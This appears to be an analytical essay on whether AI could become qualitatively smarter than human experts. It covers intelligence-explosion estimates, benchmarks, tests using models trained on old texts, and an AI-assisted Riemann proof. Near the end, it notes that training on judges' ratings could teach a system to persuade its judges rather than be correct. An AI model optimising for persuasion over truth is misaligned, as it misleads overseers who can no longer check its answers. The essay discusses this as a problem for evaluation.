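Suppose *r* is 1.2. To double efficiency, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before, because the easier ideas have gone. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. In general, each doubling takes

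2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, this is 1.35, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. The dividing line is *r* = 1.

The table shows how much depends on *r*. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| *r* | New research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
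|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 53 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

A month is a plausible time for the first doubling. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models has recently doubled about every six months, the midpoint between about eight months for training and about four for running them. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At eight times the recent pace, the first doubling would take about three weeks.

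### How large *r* is

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster, which would put *r* above 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump.

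That 60% depends almost entirely on where the range starts and ends. Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of the distance from 0.4 to 3.6 on that scale lies above 1. If they had started the range at 0.2, the chance would have been 44%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complains that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories, and worries that readers will mistake the paper's formality for evidence. Davidson and Houlden themselves call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

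The historical data are poor too. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software research over time are rare, though they exist for computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates exceed 1, but all are very uncertain. The paper measures research on language models by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, one standard component of language models owes a great deal to work on image recognition.

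Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using data from OpenAI. In the years after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so *r* comes to about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

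Computing power matters more than this suggests, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If the number of chips is fixed, so is the number of experiments that researchers can run at once with a given method. Under Ho and Whitfill's weights, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips multiplies research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. With *r* at 0.96, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 1.6 times as long as the last. They calculate that this bottleneck cuts all their estimates of *r* to a third of their original values, which puts them all below 1.

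Forethought treats the shortage of experiments, and the months it takes to train each new model, as the two main obstacles to an explosion. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed stock of chips can do more of both over time. This helps only if experiments that use little computing power are informative, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already allows for scarce computing power, but their allowance is smaller than Ho and Whitfill's, and they partly offset it with an allowance for AI researchers becoming smarter.

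Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter with an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different computing budgets and measures how much less the teams with smaller budgets discover. The result would be far more informative than another estimate from published papers, although only a few companies could afford to run the experiment at the scale of the largest models.

Even if *r* is fairly low, progress could still speed up sharply because of the initial jump. Overall, Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI. Some earlier predictions are much faster. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes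 infinite at 18 months.

### Efficiency and new abilities

These figures all measure how much computing power a given level of performance requires. If software became 1,000 times as efficient and developers used the gain only to run more copies, they would have 1,000 times as many broad experts, each no smarter than before. Ho and Whitfill point out that most models of an intelligence explosion describe AI becoming more numerous, while most people who talk about one imagine AI becoming smarter. Even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that mostly produced babble, would do little for science.

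Developers can also use efficiency gains to train a larger model for the same price. Forethought gives the example of GPT-3, which was essentially a much larger GPT-2 and yet could write working code and translate between languages. Growth in size therefore produced abilities that were new for language models, but people already had them, so we can't tell from this example whether further growth would produce abilities that no person has.

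Eth and Davidson think improvements in what AI can do have mattered more in recent years than improvements in efficiency, but they model efficiency because it is easier to measure. Because *r* therefore measures gains in efficiency, a high *r* is not evidence for the qualitative account.

The modellers have to convert effective compute into levels of ability. Davidson and Houlden do this with a guess from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about the effect of a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress at the recent rate. It might turn 30,000 top-level AI researchers running at 30 times human speed into 30 million running at 120 times human speed. Each would be above the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. That would comfortably exceed the AI Futures Project's threshold of twice the gap, at least in AI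 research. But both the estimate and the threshold measure only how much more skilled the AI would be, not whether its intelligence would be of a different kind.

Davidson and Houlden list among their model's limitations that it leaves out specific abilities and the possibility that superhuman AI would open up a radically new approach. Genewein and colleagues think no one can yet say how growth in effective compute will translate into ability. Exponential growth in compute will bring only steady progress if each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, but it will bring exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to compute.

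One of Davidson and Houlden's estimates comes closer to a difference in kind. They think training could become about 10,000 times more efficient, at which point it would need as little computation as human learning does. They think it could then improve a good deal further, though how far is mostly guesswork. An AI past that point would need less computation to learn than any person does, but it might still need more examples.

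### Which loop could produce a new ability

Genewein and colleagues describe three loops through which AI could improve AI: better designs, better data and better division of labour. The loops differ considerably in what they could add.

Better division of labour seems the least likely to produce a kind of intelligence foreign to us. AI could learn to assign tasks to agents, share their results and stop them from repeating one another's work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort needed people to move agents between problems, and an AI that did this well would make such groups faster and cheaper. But if no member of the group can form a certain concept, dividing the work better will not enable the group to form it. The exception would be a group so tightly connected that it worked as one mind, as Bostrom imagines, but building one would depend more on how the system was designed than on how its work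 was managed.

Better data can go further, at least where there is a way to check the answers. Developers can let a model attempt problems many times and train the next model on the solutions that pass the check. A model that gets each step right more often can finish longer chains of steps and so solve harder problems, and developers can train its successor on those solutions. AlphaZero improved in roughly this way, by learning to choose immediately the moves it had previously found only by search. Some of the concepts it formed were new to grandmasters.

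The data loop is much weaker where nothing checks the answers. A model that writes essays on the causes of Alzheimer's and then trains on the ones it rates highest will become more fluent at expressing its existing views, but not necessarily more accurate. Some gains from data also come only once. Bostrom gave the example of an AI that improves by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this improvement is plausible, but not that it is a reason to expect sustained growth. Language models have already trained on much of what people have written, so they can't get the same gain from reading it again.

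Better designs are the most plausible source of a new kind of ability, because a system's design determines how much it can consider at once and what it can retain. But the most obvious thing current designs lack is an ability every human already has. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom compares today's AI to a brilliant, very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day at the job, because it can't go on learning from its work. An AI that could do so would be a better broad expert.

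A design that went beyond human intelligence might, for example, consider 50 interacting causes of a disease at once and learn how they combine. AI researchers could look for such designs without understanding them in advance, by building many and keeping whichever predict best. But the search would select only for abilities that improved test scores. Known discoveries make convenient tests, but a human mind could reach all of them. If researchers used these tests, a design with an ability that no human has might score no better than a merely competent one, and they would discard it.

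Improvement through this loop could also be slow, unlike hardware improvement. An analysis of computer algorithms in general, which Forethought cites, found that almost half of the families studied had hardly become more efficient on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year. Nobody knows which group the best learning algorithms belong to.

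### How much AI research AI does

The Week reports that by the summer of 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both declared that the singularity had arrived, and that Demis Hassabis had spoken in May of its "foothills". Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected that none of them had defined the term. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

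Measurements are more useful than these declarations, though most come from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough. But generous ratings alone can't explain so large an increase in six months.

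Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. If that 26% took no time at all and everything else went on as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This is a small-scale example of Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger, as METR's rough estimate of a doubling suggests. Both figures measure the pace of progress, which a company could double with an AI that had only ordinary engineering skills but could work around the clock.

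A small study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), looked at the quality of agents' work. The researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

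Two cases are a small sample, stronger models have appeared since, and researchers may be especially critical of a machine's rewrite of their own project. Still, the agents fell short of expert human standards in the part of research that requires more than engineering skill. This counts against the view that AI is already a broad expert in AI research, and more strongly against the view that it has gone beyond one. It also matters for the design loop, because an AI that cannot yet produce a result that specialists in its own field accept is unlikely to invent a new way of thinking.

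Others expect this weakness to pass quickly. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) describes a paper by more than 20 researchers, which reports that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. If that happens, the feedback loop will have far more labour available than it has now. But the length of these projects is measured by how long they take people, and a project can take months either because it has many ordinary steps or because nobody can start until someone has the right idea.

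## Tests that would separate the two accounts

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, also rates tasks by how long they take people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

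METR could add longer tasks, but it measures a task's length by how long humans take to do it, so it cannot assign a length to a task that no human can do. If a model found a cure for Alzheimer's that no number of neurologists could have found, the cure would not lengthen the model's horizon. Even a horizon of a thousand years would only mean that the model could replace a thousand years of human work.

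Exams written by experts can't test beyond expert level, because the people who set the questions have to know the answers. Near that level, an exam can even penalise the better system. If the answer key is wrong on five questions in 100, a system that gets everything right scores 95, while one that shares the examiners' mistakes scores 100. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a 2026 preprint in which physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 supposedly wrong answers by AI models to physics benchmarks. Only 12 contained real errors of physics. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, faulty reference answers or graders who rejected correct work. One leading model's score on the CritPt benchmark rose from about 32% to 94.4%, though the higher score is for only the 54 problems that survived the audit, with four attempts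 allowed at each.

### Models trained only on old texts

Examiners could instead ask an AI to make a discovery that they already know about but it does not. In an interview, Hassabis asked whether a system could "come up with relativity back in the days that Einstein did", using the information Einstein had. He proposed a more specific test at an AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). Developers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects an AI to pass within a decade.

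The answer would be easy to grade. In general relativity, the point at which a planet comes closest to the Sun moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this is about 5 × 10^−7 radians per orbit, and 415 orbits a century bring it to 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit was off by this amount. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out, Einstein adjusted nothing to make the number fit. The theory also predicts that starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. A model that derived both results from the same few principles would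 almost certainly have found Einstein's theory, whatever it called it.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) expects language models to fail. Newton's theory fitted nearly all the observations of the time, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have gained little by replacing it. On Zahavy's argument, such a system would have blamed Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, as astronomers did (The Decoder, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*). Einstein started by imagining that a person in free fall would not feel gravity. Zahavy thinks this kind of leap requires a simulation of physical experience, which language models lack. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

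The concession matters because a library from 1911 contains many of those assumptions. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. In 1911 he used it to calculate the bending of starlight, and got half the correct value. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. A model with a 1911 cutoff would be finishing Einstein's work, which is still very hard. A cutoff of 1904, before special relativity, would better test whether a model can develop the new concepts itself. Either cutoff is fairer than the pre-Newtonian thought experiment, which removes most of the evidence as well as the concepts.

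A model that passed would have formed a basic concept that was in none of its texts, which would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier. It would not be evidence that AI can think in ways humans can't, since Einstein formed the same concept. Any test based on a known human discovery can show at most that an AI matches the best human scientists at forming concepts, which the broad-expert account also requires.

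### What talkie and GPT-1900 can do

Existing models are far too weak for the test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They believed it was the largest model of its kind. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

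The twin did better on average, even after Levine and colleagues removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the knowledge gap, and the two models performed similarly in basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers attribute much of the remaining gap to the scans. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

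One experiment tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. The researchers showed models of different sizes, all trained on the old texts, a few examples of Python code, then gave them new problems with 100 attempts at each. The models did far worse than ones trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had some grasp of inverse operations, but that is far less than it would need to discover general relativity.

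Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a smaller model with 3.3 billion parameters, on texts written before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at relativity and quantum mechanics. When he gave it the results of famous experiments, it sometimes replied that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but he considered it too small to reason properly. These replies may have been luck, and choosing the decisive experiments for the model already does part of the discovery.

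Independent tests confirm how limited these models are. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave them school science questions, most with four possible answers. On the harder set, GPT-1900 got 23.9% right, about the same as guessing, and talkie got 35.6%. A modern model less than a third of talkie's size got 51.6%. Models trained on modern texts do better even on questions about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 for historical knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

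Later knowledge also leaks into these models. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. Levine and colleagues report that it also reproduces some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. Conversation training added more modern influence, because Claude models graded talkie's answers and talked with it. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in their model, whose training text stops at 1913, by taking example answers from texts of the period. They don't claim to have removed every leak. A success on the 1911 test could be worthless as evidence if the training text included even one later editor's preface about Einstein.

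Failure by talkie shows little about language models in general, for a different reason. Talkie was trained with far less computation than GPT-4, and nobody would expect even GPT-4 to discover general relativity. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are roughly 1,000 times higher.

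A much larger model may not be possible, because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If even the best model trained on this text fails, defenders of AI could blame the shortage of text, but they would be conceding that the model learns much less from its evidence than Einstein did, since he read far less than a trillion tokens.

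### Other ways to ask for a discovery

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which an AI has to rediscover a known breakthrough. The AI could ask for experiments, and human judges would tell it when an experiment had not been possible at the time. This removes one unfair feature of the 1911 proposal, which limits the AI to existing writing even though scientists can also run experiments. The judges would have to avoid revealing too much, because even a refusal gives the AI a hint about which questions matter.

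Other researchers avoid old texts altogether. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without their field's technical terms and ask ordinary models to solve them. This is much cheaper, but the solution was probably in the model's training data, and the model may recognise the puzzle despite the rewording. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggests using a discovery made after the model's training ended, to see whether the model starts to generate the right questions. Researchers could then test the strongest models instead of the weakest. But recent papers often contain most of what leads to the next one, so the model may have little left to work out.

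### Unfamiliar games and hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI can learn something new without any reading. It consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but the best AI at release scored about 0.5%.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a human reference player finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is roughly

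(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap near the human level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. This prevents a system from doing well by trying millions of moves.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. If Astra had finished every level with the same efficiency, 62.7% would mean it took about 1.26 times as many actions as the human player. The gap suggests that the model could work out the rules but sometimes lost track of what it had learned, although the scores alone don't prove this.

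Both results count against the claim that AI can learn only from enormous numbers of examples. But they don't show that it learns better than people, because under the cap a system that needs half as many actions as the human scores practically the same as one that needs just as many. People also designed the games to be solvable by people. A version without the cap would measure AI's lead better, but only on tasks that humans can do.

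SuperARC, a test that Hector Zenil's group published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, is meant to measure intelligence without capping it at the human level. Zenil told Nautilus that most tests, even those for language models, are based on what an intelligent human would do. He defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, which no human could achieve. SuperARC therefore grades tasks by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program, which Legg and Hutter also use for their weights.

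Zenil and his colleagues estimate this length for short sequences by running a vast number of tiny programs and counting how often each sequence comes out. If a share *m* of the programs that stop produce a sequence, its estimated complexity is −log₂ *m* bits, so a sequence produced by one in 1,024 of them has an estimated complexity of ten bits. The system being tested has to continue such sequences or write programs that generate them. A program that only lists the terms reproduces the sequence but shows no abstraction.

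This solves part of the examiners' problem, because they can generate a sequence from a rule they could never have worked out themselves. But a high score could come from speed alone. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly two billion programs of up to 30 bits. At 100 bits there are more than 10^30, so a system that regularly found rules of that length would need a better method than trying everything. The test would still not show whether people could learn that method. The question is premature for now, because some newer models have scored lower than earlier ones.

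### Comparing a system with growing groups of experts

The two accounts differ most clearly over what more people and more time could achieve, which researchers could test directly. They would collect open problems with checkable solutions, such as settling a mathematical conjecture or finding a molecule that attaches to a given protein. An AI would work on them in secret. Groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 experts would work on the same problems for a month, a year and ten years, with ordinary computers but no AI. The researchers would have to include problems the AI failed to solve, because counting only its successes would be unfair to the humans.

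The tests would also have to limit the AI's labour, so that it could not succeed through numbers or speed alone. One way is to measure how quickly the AI does routine work in the same field, use that speed to convert its running time into expert-years, and give it no more expert-years than the smallest human group has. If it still solves problems that a group with 1,000 times as much labour cannot, numbers and speed do not explain its success.

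The human groups should catch up with the AI as they grow if the broad-expert account is right. If the qualitative account is right, their results should level off, and they should still be unable to solve some of the problems that the AI solved.

Slow progress would be hard to distinguish from none. Suppose each expert-year has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a given problem. A group that puts in 1,000 expert-years will solve it about 10% of the time, and one that puts in 30,000 will solve it about 95% of the time. If the organisers put 1,000 expert-years into each of 20 such problems, they could expect about two solutions, but there is a 13% chance that they would get none and wrongly conclude that the problems were beyond humans. At $200,000 per expert-year, the test would cost $4 billion.

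If human experts failed to catch up with the AI, supporters of the broad-expert account could explain the result away by asking for more experts or another decade. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence would at least set a limit of tens of thousands of experts and ten years. If the experts did catch up, people who expect qualitatively smarter AI could reply that the problems were too easy or that the AI was not yet advanced enough. That reply is fair the first time, but it gets weaker each time a stronger AI fails to stay ahead of the experts.

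Nobody is likely to pay for the full test, but research sometimes provides rough versions of it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a problem about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together, that several physicists working together had failed to solve. ChatGPT proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," said Andrew Strominger of Harvard. "Maybe we'd have never gotten it." We can't find out now that the answer is published, because any physicist in the field who works on the problem will know that it has been solved.

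Work on the Riemann Hypothesis has come closer to a real comparison. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved it. They had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced" him.

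A human may have solved the problem at about the same time. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If his proof is correct, one person with enough time could solve the problem, as the broad-expert account predicts. If it contains a fatal mistake, we will learn much less, because someone else might have found a proof in another 20 years.

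### Teaching people the system's solutions

People may be able to understand a solution that they could never have found. A second experiment would test this by having an AI teach its solutions to experts. The four grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero took part in a small version of this experiment, but a stronger version would use solutions that nobody understands yet. The AI would write lessons and answer questions. The experts would then use the method on new problems without help and look for mistakes that the examiners had planted in the method. A comparison group would spend the same time on ordinary study.

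If AI's advantage comes from breadth, speed and numbers, people should eventually be able to understand every AI solution with good teaching, though a long one might take a team. If AI can think in concepts that humans can't grasp, people should still fail to understand some solutions, however good the teaching becomes.

When human experts fail to learn a method from an AI, people will usually blame the AI's teaching. Researchers could check this by giving the same lessons to a different AI that does not know the method. If the second AI learns it and experts with plenty of time do not, the lessons are probably adequate. When the experts succeed, a believer in the qualitative account can say that they learned only a simplified version. Researchers can check this too by comparing the experts' accuracy with the AI's. If the AI's method predicts 95% of new cases correctly and the experts stay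 at 80% after years of practice, with unlimited time and paper for each case, they haven't learned part of the method.

At first sight, the Riemann proof is already a solution that is hard to teach. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

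The proof's length is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first claimed a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000. He had made no effort to keep the proof short and expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. At one line per second, a person could read the code in about 4,700 hours, or a little over two working years, but wouldn't understand much at that speed.

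First proofs are often much longer than they need to be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini used about 500 pages to argue that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and his argument had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give more credit for "proof digestion", which means explaining a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". How far mathematicians can shorten the Riemann proof will be better evidence of which account is right than how confused they were in its first weeks. Anthropic describes an earlier result by Claude about the Riemann zeta function, which came out of an unsuccessful attempt at the hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied that result to understand it and how it related to earlier research, so not all AI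 work in this field arrives as unreadable code.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that the AI's result is not one. They are right that mathematicians want more than a verdict of true or false. But if a proof must by definition be understood by humans, then no AI can have a proof that humans can't understand, whatever the teaching experiment finds. The experiment can still test whether people can learn what makes Claude's 17 million lines work, whether or not we call them a proof.

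### Grading answers that no judge can follow

Both experiments need someone to judge whether the AI is right. If the AI knows more than its judges, they may reject a correct answer because it looks strange, or accept a wrong one because it is well written. The second danger is serious because AI is already more persuasive than elite debaters. Training a system on such judgments would make it better at convincing the judges, which could look much like growing intelligence.

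Judges can split some answers, such as a long report with many sources, into parts and check each part separately. This doesn't work for problems whose parts all depend on one another.

A formal proof removes most of the difficulty because checking it is far easier than finding it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step in Lean, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisation that develops Lean was able to declare "full confidence" in the proof without anybody having to understand it.

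People still have to check that the code proves the right statement, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different one. Reports differ on whether anyone has done this. The Hindustan Times article on Alpöge's announcement said that nobody outside his team had yet reported this check, while Techno-Science, describing the verification on the following day, says that the verifiers confirmed the match and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated their checks. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed to have proved a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, the result that many specialists had wanted from OpenAI. That proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released at the time of the reports.

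Outside mathematics, experiments serve the same purpose. As Science 2.0 stresses, a theory that predicts a new result deserves more trust than one that explains a known result, because its inventor could not have adjusted it to fit. Judges can apply this test without understanding the theory. Suppose an AI predicts in advance which of two drugs will do better in each of 20 trials, and is right 18 times. A specialist who is right 60% of the time would do that well in only about one of every 280 sets of 20 trials. The AI evidently knows something useful, even if no one can understand its explanation.

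The News International describes a Yale laboratory where Claude controls the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom and collects the data, and can do a week's worth of human work in one night. Logan Wright, who teaches a class at Yale on AI in physics research, expects that AI will soon design an experiment that people can't understand. They will still be able to check whether it gives the predicted result.

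Different kinds of ability can produce the same correct prediction. The AI that picked 18 of 20 drugs may have a new concept, or it may have read 100,000 trial reports that no specialist had time to read. To find out which, researchers would have to give the specialists the same reports and enough time, and then try to teach them the AI's method.

Many questions cannot be settled by a proof or a quick experiment. Nobody can rerun history to test an explanation of the First World War, or wait 200 years to see whether advice about a constitution was good. Judgments about which scientific questions deserve attention are nearly as hard to test, because the results may come decades later or never. If an AI surpassed us on such questions, we might be unable to tell its insights from confident nonsense. The clearest evidence will therefore come from mathematics, programming and the faster experimental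 sciences, but a system that surpasses human understanding in those fields may not do so in any other.

The table lists observations that would favour one account, along with some that people may wrongly take as decisive.

| Observation | Account it favours | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups of experts, given more time, solve everything the AI solved | Broad-expert | The problems may have been too easy |
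| The groups' results level off, while an AI with no more labour than the smallest group solves the rest | Qualitative | More experts or years might still have succeeded |
| Experts learn the AI's methods and apply them as well as it does | Broad-expert | Researchers may have tested only teachable methods |
| A short, clearly written solution resists years of teaching, though another AI learns it from the same lessons | Qualitative | Someone may yet find a better explanation |
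| Masullo's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis turns out to be correct | Broad-expert | It is a single problem |
| An AI's predictions beat those of specialists who have the same data and ample time, and they cannot learn its method | Qualitative | The method may be an enormous list of special cases |
| A correct proof is too long for anyone to read | Neither | It may contain a simple idea or none |
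| A model that knows nothing written after 1904 derives relativity | Neither, but it counts against the abstraction barrier | Later knowledge may have leaked in |
| An AI gets full marks on expert exams or ARC-AGI-3 | Neither | The scores cannot go much above the human level |
| An AI's time horizon reaches many years | Neither | The measure covers only tasks that humans can do |
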